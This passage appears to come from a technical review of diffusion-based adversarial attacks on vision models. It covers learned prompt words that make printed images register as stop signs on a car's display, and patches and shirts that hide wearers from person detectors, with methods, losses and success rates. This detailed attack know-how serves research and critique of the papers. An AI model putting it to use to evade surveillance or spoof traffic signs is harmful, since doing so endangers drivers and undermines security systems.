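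Finally, they printed 11 images on ordinary paper and held them in front of a Tesla Model 3. Eight appeared as stop signs on the driver's display. They had chosen the 11 for their high scores on other detectors, so an average image would not reach this 73% success rate, and the attack was less reliable at other distances. The outcome also depended on which model generated the image. The prompt for a blue square stop sign with "hello" and checkerboard paint fooled the car with Stable Diffusion 2 but failed with DeepFloyd. Google Duet produced two of the successful images from the plain prompt "stop sign", because its signs hardly looked like stop signs.

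### Asking for a picture that works from every angle

A camera in a moving car captures most signs from the side at some point. Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, studied how well prompted images remain effective at different angles. They wrote 15 prompts by removing features from "a photo of a stop sign" and generated 50 images from each. They pasted every image into a scene and simulated views from one side to the other in one-degree steps, which gave about 9,000 tests per prompt.

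The detector's confidence was highest near the frontal view, and prompts that changed more features generally did worse. But results also varied considerably among prompts that changed the same number of features, and only a few worked well. The wording therefore affects how well an image works from different angles, so it may be worth searching for better wording.

The obvious first attempt is to ask for the desired result in the prompt. Ji and colleagues added instructions, such as a request for a sign "detectable at multiple angles", at the beginning, middle or end of the prompts. The instructions made the results worse in 16 of 18 comparisons and did the most harm at the beginning.

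Ji and colleagues conclude that the text encoder cannot interpret an abstract goal like this. That seems right, since image generators learn from captions, which describe what a picture shows and rarely how well a detector would recognise it from the side. But this explains only why the instruction doesn't help, not why it does harm. The extra words may draw the model's attention away from "stop sign", in which case any irrelevant phrase of the same length would do as much harm. They did not test such a phrase.

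### Learning a word

They solved this by inventing a word. The text encoder represents each word, or part of a word, as a vector before it processes the whole prompt, and that vector doesn't have to match an existing word. A technique called textual inversion uses this to teach a diffusion model a particular object or style. It adds a new word to the vocabulary and adjusts only its vector until prompts containing the word give pictures like the user's examples.

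AngleRoCL needs no example pictures and uses a detector's output instead. In each training step, Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a picture from a prompt such as "a blue square stop sign" with the new word inserted. The program places the picture in a scene, distorts it as if a camera were viewing it from an angle $\theta$, and runs YOLOv5. The loss is

$$L = 10\,\max\big(0.8 - \text{Det}(I_\theta),\; 0\big)$$

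where $\text{Det}(I_\theta)$ is the detector's confidence that the distorted image $I_\theta$ contains a stop sign. The loss is zero once confidence reaches 0.8, so training concentrates on the angles at which the attack still fails. Training used nine angles between $-75$ and 75 degrees, 39 prompts and 50,000 steps, and changed nothing but the vector of the new word.

Afterwards, anybody with the vector can add the word to a prompt and generate as many images as they like without further optimisation. Here are the average success rates over all angles and five detectors for plain prompts, prompts with an instruction, and prompts with the learned word:

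| What the prompt changes | Plain | Instruction first | Instruction in the middle | Instruction last | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 34% | 49% | 50% | 76% |
| Shape | 31% | 11% | 27% | 27% | 43% |
| Colour | 45% | 23% | 36% | 38% | 65% |
| Text | 50% | 31% | 48% | 43% | 62% |
| Pattern | 38% | 16% | 41% | 32% | 57% |
| All four | 28% | 16% | 25% | 29% | 46% |

The main results are relative gains in success rate of 58.96% in digital tests and 82.41% in physical ones. In the digital tests, which used six street scenes, the learned word raised the average success rate of Sato and colleagues' prompts from 23.79% to 36.02%, a relative gain of 51.4%. The 58.96% figure is the average of the relative gains in the six scenes, which gives a lot of weight to scenes where the attack hardly worked without the learned word. In the physical test, on a road beside a college,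 the rate rose from 28.37% to 51.75%.

The digital tests included almost edge-on views, where no detector could recognise much, while the physical tests stopped at 70 degrees, so the higher physical rates do not mean that printing strengthens the attack. Ji and colleagues also do not state how they picked the 25 pairs of images for the physical test. In a further test with ten images per method at each of three sites, the learned word improved the rate by between 61% and 106%.

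Part of the gain comes from testing on YOLOv5, the detector used to train the word. The results without YOLOv5 are a better measure of transfer, and the gains are still substantial. The average for the other four detectors rose from 24.3% to 35.2% in the digital tests, a gain of 45%, and from 31.7% to 49.5% in the physical test, a gain of 56%. When Ji and colleagues instead optimised the pixels of a picture directly, the picture worked well on the angles and detectors used for training but poorly on others.

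They also tried the word with prompts from *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a system in which several language-model agents together design a patch and place it in a scene. With these prompts, the word raised the physical success rate from 22.72% to 65.86%.

### What the learned word may have learned

AngleRoCL's loss does not penalize pictures for looking like a real stop sign. A real stop sign is easy to detect from many angles, so the simplest way for training to lower the loss is to make the new word cancel the rest of the prompt and bring back the red octagon.

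The results are compatible with this. The new word's vector was more similar to that of "red" than to that of any other colour or shape word Ji and colleagues reported, although the similarity was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With prompts that changed the sign's colour, the word raised YOLOv5's detection rate from 21% to 62%. Ji and colleagues think this suggests that the word compensates for missing features. It could do so by adding patterns people don't notice, which would be an attack, or by making the sign redder, which would mostly undo the prompt's colour change.

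The problem is clearer in some of the MAGIC prompts. One asks for a red octagon with white letters spelling "STOP", which describes an ordinary stop sign, so a detector that reports a stop sign in the resulting picture is correct.

Asking people whether they see a stop sign in images made with and without the word would show which explanation is better, but Ji and colleagues report no such user study. Their results show that a learned word can make a picture easier to detect from the side, but not that it makes a better disguise.

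The success rate also falls with distance. When the images covered about 5% of the scene instead of 30%, it fell from 52% to 20% for signs with an altered shape, but only from 92% to 87% for unaltered signs. The training keeps the distance fixed and varies only the horizontal angle, so the word may work less well on a distant sign or one seen from below.

### Replacing the subject of the picture

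Hiding a person needs a different kind of word search, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which subject will work. Yan and colleagues published one, Diff-NAT, in March 2026. It starts from the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and makes the vector for "dog" adjustable, while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. The gradient of the usual detection loss travels back through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the text encoder to that one vector:

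$$e_{\text{dog}} \leftarrow e_{\text{dog}} - \eta_1\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial e_{\text{dog}}}$$

AngleRoCL adds a word that works with many prompts. Diff-NAT replaces the subject itself, and the result serves a single patch.

The method alternates between searching for a word and searching the starting noise. Changing the word is meant to move the patch from one kind of subject to another, and changing the noise is meant to find the best picture of that kind. Training lasts 630 epochs, and the search switches "every 15 and 200 epochs". The total would fit three stretches of 200 epochs on the noise, separated by two stretches of 15 on the word. In that case, the word would change during only 30 epochs.

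For the noise, Yan and colleagues keep a running direction $g$, to which each update adds the latest gradient scaled to length one. They then move every entry of the latent by 0.02 against the sign of $g$ and clip it:

$$z_T \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(z_T - 0.02\,\text{sign}(g),\; -0.2,\; 0.2\big)$$

The clipping is meant to keep the noise close to a standard Gaussian, but the printed limits of $-0.2$ and 0.2 would move it further away. Only about 16% of the values in Gaussian noise lie between those limits. The first update would set most of the others to one of the two limits, and the standard deviation of the latent would drop from 1 to about 0.19. A diffusion model normally starts from much stronger noise, so it would probably produce a poor picture from this latent. The GAN patch uses the same formula, but with a limit of 50.

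More likely, the program clips the change from the original noise, or the limit of 0.2 is a mistake. If it clips the change, each entry can move by at most 0.2, and ten updates in the same direction are enough to reach that limit. The search would then cover a smaller region than AdvLogo's, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.33. The paper links to its code, which should show which explanation is correct. Anyone reimplementing the method from the equations alone could end up with quite a different attack.

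### Is it the word or the resolution?

Yan and colleagues tested both parts of the search on YOLOv3, where a lower AP means a stronger attack:

| What the search changes | Patch size in pixels | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 256 × 256 | 32.97% |
| Noise only | 256 × 256 | 56.53% |
| Both | 256 × 256 | 22.87% |
| Noise only | 512 × 512 | 24.24% |

At 256 pixels, changing the word is clearly more useful than changing the latent. A change to the word influences every denoising step and every part of the picture, so a small number of values can have a large effect. The word doesn't give the search more freedom, since its vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, while the latent of a 256-pixel image has 4,096.

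But at 512 pixels, the noise search alone did almost as well as the full method did at 256. Yan and colleagues explain that diffusion models work better at the higher resolution, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally generates. The poor result of the noise search at 256 pixels may therefore have more to do with the patch size than with the fixed prompt. The table has no result for the full method at 512 pixels, which would be needed to show how much the word search contributes at that resolution.

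The same difference in size affects their comparison of fixed prompts, in which AP ranged from 24.24% for a dog to 60.11% for a sunflower field. Those patches were all 512 pixels wide, so they can be compared fairly with each other but not with the full method's smaller patch, which had an AP of 22.87%. If anything, the smaller size put the full method at a disadvantage. Word search probably saves the user from a bad choice of subject, but it is still unclear whether it does much better than a good one.

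### From dog to bird

The subject of the patch changes during the optimisation. Yan and colleagues give the example of a dog that eventually becomes a bird, and they regard this as the method's main advantage.

Diff-NAT also gives the user only partial control over what the patch shows. The user chooses the first word and the phrase around it, and the diffusion model limits the result to things it can draw, but the detector's gradient determines the final subject. No term in the loss keeps the word's vector near a starting word such as "dog", and the vector need not end up at "bird" or any other real word. It can stop between words, where the picture may still look natural but show a subject that no word names.

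The user has some control over the result. They can look at the patches as the search produces them and stop while the animal is still a dog, or run the search several times and pick a result they like. But they can only choose among the patches the search produces, so somebody who wants a picture of their own dog on a T-shirt, or a patch that suits a particular uniform, can't count on getting one.

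For somebody who only wants to avoid attention, losing the requested subject hardly matters, since a bird on a shirt is no more suspicious than a dog. So it seems best to treat looking natural and showing what the user asked for as separate properties. Diff-NAT aims for a natural look but gives up the user's choice of subject. A penalty on the distance between the adjusted vector and the original one for "dog" would restore some of that choice, but would probably weaken the attack. The result for the 512-pixel dog suggests that the attack could lose little strength when the original subject already suits it. It might lose much more if the user insists on sunflowers.

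### Prompts that match the surroundings

*Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents PG-ECAP, a method that uses the prompt to make the patch blend in with a place. (This is a different group from the ones that made AdvDenoise and UV-Attack.) For a patch to wear in a forest, the prompt is "a picture full of leaf-like green colors". The method keeps the words fixed and changes only the starting noise, using Stable Diffusion 2 with seven denoising steps.

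Without further constraints, the patch gradually stopped matching the prompt, so Li and colleagues added two penalties. The first concerns the cross-attention maps $A$, which record how strongly each region of the image responds to each word. They save the maps from the first picture, $A^{\text{initial}}$, and penalise any departure from them:

$$L_{\text{prompt}} = 1 - \text{average of}\;\frac{A\cdot A^{\text{initial}}}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert A^{\text{initial}}\rVert}$$

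The average runs over denoising steps and layers of the network. The reasoning is that the keys and values computed from a fixed prompt don't change, so the words can lose their influence only through the maps. The second penalty compares the finished latent $z_0$ with that of the first picture:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = 1 - e^{-(z_0 - z_0^{\text{initial}})^2}$$

If the program applies this to each entry and averages the results, the pull back towards the first picture is strongest when an entry has moved by about 0.7. The pull weakens beyond that, and at a distance of 2 it is less than a tenth as strong, so the penalty does little to bring back entries that have already moved a long way.

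Both penalties tie the patch to one particular picture rather than to the prompt. They would penalize a different picture that was just as leafy, and if the first picture matched the forest badly, they would keep it that way. When Li and colleagues varied the weights, larger penalties made the patches look more natural but weakened the attack, as expected.

On INRIA, the patches lowered the mAP of the detectors they were made for to between 9.70% (YOLOv2) and 40.76% (YOLOv4). The result for DETR, 25.70%, was only modestly better than the 32.00% achieved by a plain grey patch. Against YOLOv5, the leafy patch reached 16.00%, compared with 79.95% for the grey one. New patches made with a desert prompt and an ocean prompt averaged 19.9% on the same detector, so changing the surroundings raised mAP by only about four points, far less than the spread Yan and colleagues found among their subjects.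 The detectors differ, but broad textures may leave the search more room than a prompt for a particular scene.

Li and colleagues also asked ten people to rate how well shirts made with nine methods matched a green background, on a scale from 1 to 7. Shirts made with their method averaged 5.56, and the next best averaged 3.00. The comparison favored their method because they had prompted the diffusion model for green leaves, while most of the other patches were not designed to be green. Still, the result shows that a prompt makes it easy to match a patch to a place, which is harder with a GAN trained on a fixed set of categories.

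They then printed repeats of the leafy pattern all over a long-sleeved shirt and filmed people wearing it in four places. YOLOv5, the detector they had optimised it against, missed the wearer in 94% of frames on average. The rate was slightly higher in a lobby (96%) than in woodland (93%), so matching the surroundings had no noticeable effect on the detector. It only helps the shirt avoid attention from people nearby, and a shirt covered in leaves would have lost that advantage in the lobby.

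## Turning a chosen picture into a patch

BadPatch starts from a picture that the user supplies, so the user controls the subject, unlike with Diff-NAT. Wang and colleagues posted it in 2024 as DiffPatch and published it in the 2025 workshop proceedings of ICCV, a computer vision conference. The method has to find a latent from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the picture, then alter that latent until the detector fails, while keeping the subject recognizable.

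Attacks on image classifiers had already used this approach. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes DiffAttack, which treats an attack as a special kind of photo editing. It recovers a latent for a photograph and changes that latent directly. This largely alters recognisable visual content, whereas a conventional attack adds fine noise. The drawback is that people notice changes to content.

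### Recovering the noise behind a picture

The starting noise is known for a picture that Stable Diffusion generated, but has to be worked out for a photograph or a logo. Lin and colleagues add random noise to the picture, but this isn't enough because, as *MDP* (2023) points out, denoising may not then recover the original.

DDIM inversion instead runs the deterministic sampler backwards. With the abbreviations $a_t$ and $b_t$ from the discussion of gradients, one denoising step is $z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. Solving for the noisier latent $z_t$ gives an equation with $z_t$ on both sides, since the network needs $z_t$ to predict the noise. The inversion therefore uses the prediction at the latent it already has:

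$$z_t \approx \frac{z_{t-1} - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c)}{a_t}$$

If the steps are small, the two predictions are nearly the same and so is the result. The program starts from the encoded picture $z_0$ and increases the noise level step by step until it reaches the chosen one.

*Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) explains why this breaks down in text-to-image programs. Each step adds a slight error. Without guidance the total stays negligible, but classifier-free guidance magnifies it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler multiplies the conditional prediction by 7.5 and the unconditional one by $-6.5$, then adds them. If the errors in the two predictions are equal in size and unrelated, the error in the combined prediction is about ten times as large, since $\sqrt{7.5^2+6.5^2}\approx 9.9$. If the errors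 are identical, guidance doesn't magnify them. Real errors probably lie in between. Inverting with guidance switched on can also produce non-Gaussian noise, which makes the picture harder to edit.

Inverting the picture at a guidance scale of 1, which leaves out the unconditional prediction, gives better noise. But if the user then denoises at a scale of 7.5, each step uses a different prediction from the one that produced the noise, and the result drifts away from the original picture.

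### Correcting the drift with the empty prompt

Mokady and colleagues keep the path from the inversion at scale 1, $z^*_0, z^*_1, \dots, z^*_T$, as a reference. They then denoise at scale 7.5 and, at every step, adjust the unconditional embedding until the result lands as close as possible to the reference:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\lVert z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,c)\big\rVert^2$$

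Here $\bar z_t$ is the latent that the corrected process has reached. Each step starts from there rather than from the reference, so the corrections still fit together when the program later runs the whole sequence. This method, called null-text inversion, leaves the prompt and the network's weights unchanged and produces a list of embeddings, one per step. Mokady and colleagues also tried a single embedding for all steps, which reconstructed pictures significantly worse.

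Null-text inversion restores a picture by optimising the unconditional embedding, which AdvLogo adjusts to strengthen an attack. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) shows that this optimisation mostly cancels the guidance. The reference path came from the conditional prediction alone, so the guided prediction has to equal the conditional one to stay on it. That happens when the unconditional prediction equals the conditional one too, since $7.5\,\epsilon - 6.5\,\epsilon = \epsilon$. The optimised embedding is therefore close in effect to the embedding of the prompt itself, and one can skip the optimisation and use the prompt for both predictions.

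This is harmless in ordinary editing, because the user then changes the prompt and guidance pulls the image towards the new words. BadPatch never changes the prompt, so if the approximation holds, guidance has little effect, and the repeated pull towards "a dog" that keeps Lin and colleagues' patches natural is much weaker. BadPatch has to preserve the picture mainly by limiting how far the latent can move.

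Even a perfect inversion loses some fine detail, because the picture still passes through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. The loss is hardly noticeable in a photograph of a dog, but it might affect small lettering in a logo.

### A limited change, halfway up

BadPatch uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. BLIP, a captioning program, generates the prompt from the picture. The inversion stops after 25 steps, at about half the maximum noise level. Null-text inversion then corrects each of the 25 denoising steps that lead back to the picture, using ten updates per step. Mokady and colleagues timed 250 such updates at about a minute.

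Wang and colleagues then add a change $\delta$ to the half-noised latent and optimise only that:

$$P = m \odot \mathcal{D}\big(G(\bar z_{T/2} + \delta)\big), \qquad |\delta_i| \le 0.5$$

$G$ stands for the 25 corrected denoising steps, $\mathcal{D}$ for the decoder, and $m$ for a mask that cuts out the patch's shape. When $\delta$ is zero, the method returns the user's picture. Each update uses the skipped gradient described earlier and moves an entry of $\delta$ by roughly 0.003, so an entry reaches the limit after about 170 updates in the same direction. This takes fewer than nine passes through the INRIA training photographs, and the method allows 200 passes, so the limit does restrict the search.

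*SCA* (2024), which attacks classifiers by editing photographs through their latents, reports that even small changes to the latent can alter the final picture a lot. It also advises against changing the text embedding, because so much of the picture's meaning depends on it. Diff-NAT's change from dog to bird supports this advice.

Starting halfway up the noise scale makes the limit restrict which pictures the search can reach. At the top noise level, where AdvLogo works, two unrelated pictures under the same noise differ by only about 0.1 per entry, so a limit of 0.5 would let the search reach practically any picture. Halfway up, where the picture has a weight of 0.53, they still differ by about 0.75 per entry, so a change of at most 0.5 can't turn one into the other. This estimate is rough because inversion gives every picture its own noise, but it explains why the same limit can protect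 a picture at one noise level and barely restrict the search at another.

In the ablation on path length, starting from 25 steps gave a high success rate and patches that matched their descriptions better than those from other lengths. Lin and colleagues recommend nearly the same range for redrawing, 0.4 to 0.6 of the maximum, although they add fresh noise. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) also changes the latent only at less noisy steps, to keep what the original shows. The agreement is reassuring, but the best length for BadPatch presumably depends on the limit, and a longer path might work well with a stricter limit.

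Wang and colleagues tried values of the limit from 0.1 to 0.9 on four pictures. They measured average attack success and the CLIP similarity between each patch and GPT-4o's description of the original picture. They chose 0.5 as a good balance between the two, but a user who cares more about preserving the picture could reasonably pick 0.3.

### Irregular shapes and the edge of the mask

Most patches are squares, which look odd around a cartoon figure. The mask lets BadPatch cut out just the figure. The program applies the mask to the finished picture. It also shrinks the mask to the size of the latent and applies it to $\delta$, so that only the part of the latent under the figure changes. Each position in the latent corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the shrunken mask follows the outline only coarsely.

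Without the mask, details of the figure became visibly distorted as training went on. Wang and colleagues show this in one series of pictures, but give no scores and don't explain it. The optimiser may be responsible. Nothing outside the cut-out shape reaches the detector, so the latent there should get almost no gradient. It still gets a little from across the edge, because the decoder mixes neighbouring positions, and Adam turns even tiny gradients into full-sized steps if they are consistent. The background would then change a good deal for no benefit, and denoising would carry some of that change into the figure.

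Wang and colleagues also conclude that irregular patches are harder to make effective than square ones. They compared a square of random noise with an irregular patch of noise of the same area. Averaged over eleven detectors, the square hid people 17.7% of the time and the irregular patch 15.4%. But neither patch was adversarial, so the test only shows that a square is slightly better at hiding a person by covering them. They would have to optimise the same picture in both shapes to find out how much an irregular outline weakens an optimised patch.

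### Counting everybody in the photograph

The usual detection loss takes the highest score in each photograph. Suppose a detector finds three people wearing the patch, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The loss is 0.9, and the gradient comes only from the first person until their score drops below 0.8. In the meantime, the other two have no effect on how the patch is updated, though they may be standing at distances or angles where it works badly.

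BadPatch uses a loss that counts every patched person. It takes the position of each person's box as an input and matches detections to people by intersection over union (the area that two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). All three people then influence every update. With everything else the same, training was more stable and the attack became strong sooner than with the usual loss. The gain is mainly in speed, because the usual loss eventually covers the other people too. The comparison is weaker evidence about which loss would give the stronger attack after a very long run.

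### What the last few points cost

Wang and colleagues ran the optimisation twice for their main results. Here are the attack success rates for the unaltered picture and for patches after one and two rounds, each tested on the detector it was made for, with the similarity between patch and description:

| Detector | ASR, unaltered picture | ASR, one round | ASR, two rounds | Similarity, one round | Similarity, two rounds |
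|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 38.1% | 82.9% | 86.1% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 36.9% | 75.5% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 35.0% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 60.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.3% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 72.9% | 60.8% |

On YOLOv4-tiny, the first round raises attack success by almost 39 points over what the picture achieves just by covering people. The second round adds another 3.6 points but lowers similarity by 8.2. On Faster R-CNN, the second round adds only 1.2 points of success, clearly too little to justify losing 12.1 points of similarity. AdvDenoise showed the same pattern when its guidance scale rose from 6 to 10. Up to a point, an attack can get stronger through changes that people hardly mind, but after that each further gain degrades the picture.

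The success rates that BadPatch is known for, including the 79.1% that puts it level with the GAN patch on YOLOv4-tiny, therefore come from the patches that look less like the chosen picture. No single patch has both these success rates and the similarity measured after one round.

The second round probably also weakens the limit on $\delta$. If it starts from the finished patch, which is the natural reading, every entry can move by another 0.5. The limit then applies to the distance from the previous version instead of the user's picture, so over enough rounds the patch could move any distance from that picture. A single round with a looser limit, tuned to reach 79.1%, would show whether the similarity drops because the attack is stronger or because using two rounds loses more similarity than that strength requires.

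### Keeping the character and changing the picture

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, give up on preserving the picture. They preserve the thing in it, such as one particular corgi, and let the pose, viewpoint and background change. They write the attack as drawing a picture $x$ from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid C, y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid C)\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y) \propto e^{-c\,f(x,y)}$$

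The first factor is large for pictures of the concept $C$. The second is large for pictures that the attacked classifier assigns to the wrong class $y$, where $f$ is the classifier's loss for that class and $c$ sets the strength of the attack. If $C$ contains a single picture, this is a conventional attack, which looks for a picture close to it that fools the classifier. Few pictures meet both conditions in that case, but more do when $C$ contains many pictures of the same corgi.

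They support this with a theorem. Let $p_{\text{dis}}$ have the form $e^{-\beta D(x,\mu)}/Z(\beta)$, where $D$ is the distance from a central picture $\mu$, $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a smaller $\beta$ means a wider spread. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{vic}}\,\|\,p_{\text{dis}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{vic}}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[D]$$

Pictures that fool the classifier normally lie farther from the centre than pictures of the concept do, so the right-hand side is positive, and widening the concept brings the two distributions closer. The theorem holds for any widening, even one that includes other corgis, so it can't show that the result still depicts the same dog. The paper measures the distance between the distributions with the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}})$, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the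 attack results are better evidence.

To build a concept, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL on five or six photographs of an object. GPT-4o writes varied prompts, and the fine-tuned model uses them to generate 30 more pictures. They then fine-tune a second diffusion model, which takes no prompt, on the enlarged set. That takes about eight hours per concept on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. To attack, they add the classifier's gradient during denoising, which is guidance in the strict sense, then draw ten pictures and keep the best.

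They tested 26 objects with 30 wrong classes each, 780 pictures per method, against ResNet-50. Five annotators judged whether each picture showed the same item as the original, and CLIP compared the two pictures:

| Method | Success on ResNet-50 | Same item, according to annotators | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 84% | 76% | 0.81 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, one picture | 59% | 80% | 0.86 |
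| Whole concept, cautious selection | 98% | 97% | 0.83 |
| Whole concept, aggressive selection | 98% | 88% | 0.80 |

Cautious selection keeps the picture that only just fools the classifier, and aggressive selection keeps the one that fools it most confidently. The aggressive pictures transferred better to other classifiers but resembled the original less, so the trade-off applies to this method too. Even so, transfer was poor, and other classifiers chose the intended wrong class for at most 3% of the pictures.

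Some of the advantage comes from picking the best of ten draws. With one draw each, the version using the whole concept succeeded 81% of the time, slightly less often than DiffAttack. But the version using one picture succeeded only 26% of the time, so widening the concept clearly helps. The gap between 97% and 80% in the annotators' judgements is harder to attribute to the concept alone, because a method with many successful draws can choose the most faithful one.

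Zhang and colleagues propose making patches this way, with brand logos or cartoon characters printed on T-shirts, and they criticise BadPatch for producing prints that look like unnatural watermarks. But they attacked only image classifiers, with whole pictures, and printed nothing. A patch would also have to work across hundreds of photographs, which strict guidance hasn't yet achieved. They also left four of the original 30 objects out of the tests because of trouble with generating text or with cartoon-style content, which are common in the logos and cartoons they propose to use.

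### When is it still the same picture?

Pixel distance can't show whether a patch still resembles the chosen picture. Shifting a logo a centimetre to the left changes nearly every pixel along its edges, though nobody would call it a different logo. Changing one letter alters few pixels, but the logo may then read as another company's name. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about edited photographs in general, and treat resemblance and attack success as conflicting aims.

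The measures in these two papers don't settle it either. Wang and colleagues compare the patch with a description, so a different cartoon dog that fits the same words would score just as well as the one the user chose. Zhang and colleagues use CLIP to compare two whole pictures, so an image can score lower because of the new background and pose that their method is supposed to introduce. CLIP rates the single-picture attack above the concept attack, but the annotators, who were told to judge shape and colour and overlook accessories, prefer the concept attack by a wide margin.

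Which method is better seems to depend on what the user wants to keep. Someone who puts a photograph of their late dog on a shirt wants that exact photograph. BadPatch is designed to preserve it, and may well succeed after one round. A concept attack would show the same dog in a new pose, which is a different picture. A concept attack suits a football club's mascot better, because mascots appear in many poses and a new one looks normal, while a smeared snout looks suspicious.

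Logos are a harder case than Zhang and colleagues allow. A logo is a fixed drawing, so turning it or changing its pose makes it wrong. Only the background can change, which leaves a concept attack much less room. They themselves warn that too little variation makes the attack difficult. Small details also matter a great deal. In one of their examples, DiffAttack kept a sneaker's purple front and blue heel but lost a yellow line and some cyan trim, and they judged the result to be a different style of shoe.

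Whether a patch passes also depends on who sees it. The annotators saw the original and the altered version together, as the user would, but a guard in a lobby sees only the shirt and has to compare it with memory. The guard has no original in mind for an invented cartoon, so almost any tidy drawing will pass, but knows a famous logo well, perhaps in more detail than CLIP captures. A patch can therefore look wrong to the user and still look fine to passers-by, or the reverse. To cover both cases, a study would need to show people the patch on its own as well as beside its source.

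## How natural the patches look, and how that is measured

Papers on naturalistic patches use "natural" in at least three senses. A patch can pass for an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a dog. It can show what the user asked for. Or it can go unnoticed on the person wearing it. Zhang and colleagues have this third sense in mind when they imagine people telling the wearer that the logo on their T-shirt looks odd.

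A patch can look natural in one sense but not in another. Diff-NAT's bird may pass for an ordinary picture of a bird, but it no longer shows the dog the user started with. A cartoon dog with a smeared snout still shows the dog the user wanted, but it looks badly drawn. Even a good picture can be conspicuous when someone wears it. Yan and colleagues tested their printed patches by attaching 40 cm squares to volunteers, and a square that size on someone's chest would probably attract attention in a lobby.

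Most user studies test only whether the patch passes for an ordinary picture.

### Votes on single patches and on pairs

Lin and colleagues asked 114 people about DM-NAP. The participants first saw several examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch, then judged a series of pictures as natural or unnatural. Each score is the share of people who voted "natural". Hu and colleagues had earlier asked for similar votes on the GAN patch, in two surveys of 24 people each:

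| Picture | Natural votes, Hu and colleagues | Natural votes, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 100% | 99.99% |
| DM-NAP | not yet published | 69.29% |
| GAN patch | 62.5% to 75% | 14.03% |
| Noise-like patch | 8.3% | 2.63% |

Lin and colleagues' percentages match whole numbers of votes out of 114: 79 for DM-NAP, 16 for the GAN patch and 3 for the noise-like patch. This suggests that each method probably had a single patch in this part of the study. The 99.99% can't be a share of 114 votes and presumably means everyone. With 114 voters, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for DM-NAP and 6 for the GAN patch. The gap between them is far too large to come from the choice of voters, but the choice of patches could explain much of it.

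The GAN patch's score fell from at least 62.5% in Hu and colleagues' second survey to 14.03% in Lin and colleagues' survey. It seems most likely that Lin and colleagues picked a worse-looking GAN patch, or that their examples taught participants a stricter standard. If those examples resembled DM-NAP's crisp photographs, they would also have favoured DM-NAP. Contrast with uglier patches is a less likely explanation. It could have helped in Hu and colleagues' first survey, which showed three of their own patches among twelve made with earlier methods, because a slightly distorted dog looks good next to garish noise. But the second survey mixed six GAN patches with six real images, a much harder comparison.

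The second half of Lin and colleagues' study is better evidence. Each question showed a DM-NAP patch beside a GAN patch made against the same detector, and participants chose the more natural one. A clear majority chose DM-NAP in all six pairs, with an average of 80.8%. The share was 93.0% for the YOLOv4 pair, 92.1% for YOLOv3, 86.8% for YOLOv4-tiny, 85.1% for YOLOv2, and 64.0% for both YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN. This 29-point spread is well beyond the margin of error, so the size of the preference depends heavily on the individual patch.

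Using the same detector for both patches matters because making a patch look more natural can weaken its attack. Hu and colleagues made five GAN patches with different limits on the input vector and had ten people rank how natural they looked. The less natural the patches looked, the stronger the attack was. Lin and colleagues report that the DM-NAP patches in their pairs lowered detection at least about as much as the GAN patches did, so a weaker attack doesn't explain the preference.

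A choice between two pictures can't show whether either looks natural. In a third task, participants ranked three pictures from most to least natural, and some put a DM-NAP patch above a real image, even though almost everyone had accepted the real image as natural in the yes-or-no part. People can evidently find two pictures natural and still rank the artificial one higher, so a picture's rank doesn't show what share of people find it natural.

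### Ratings out of 100, and picking the best four

The highest naturalness figure for any diffusion patch is the "visual subjectivity score" of 87.3% that Chen and colleagues give for the Latent Diffusion Patch. They ran two surveys with 30 people each. In the first, participants saw the new patch and four kinds of earlier adversarial pattern one after another and scored each out of 100. In the second, participants rated three of the new patches mixed with three pictures of real cats. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores, so the 87.3% is most likely an average rating, not the share of people who found the patch natural. If all 30 participants had given a patch 60 out of 100, its average would be 60, but all of them might have voted "natural" in a yes-or-no survey. Chen and colleagues report the figure in their abstract without saying there which survey it comes from, which matters because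 a patch is more likely to be rated highly among older patterns than among real cats.

Yan and colleagues measured naturalness differently for Diff-NAT, asking 45 people to each pick the four most natural of 16 patches. Six of the patches came from Diff-NAT and the other ten from seven earlier methods, including two each from the GAN method, DM-NAP and AdvLogo. Diff-NAT's patch against YOLOv3 got the most votes, from 34 of the 45 people (75.56%).

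Somebody choosing at random would pick any given patch 25% of the time, so 25% is the baseline. Diff-NAT's six patches scored between 26.67% and 75.56%, and the ten rivals between 0% and 37.78%. On average, 40% of participants chose a given Diff-NAT patch and 16% a given rival. Diff-NAT's best-known figure, 75.56%, comes from one unusually successful patch. Without it, the method's average drops to 32%, which is still above the rivals' average but below the best rival's score.

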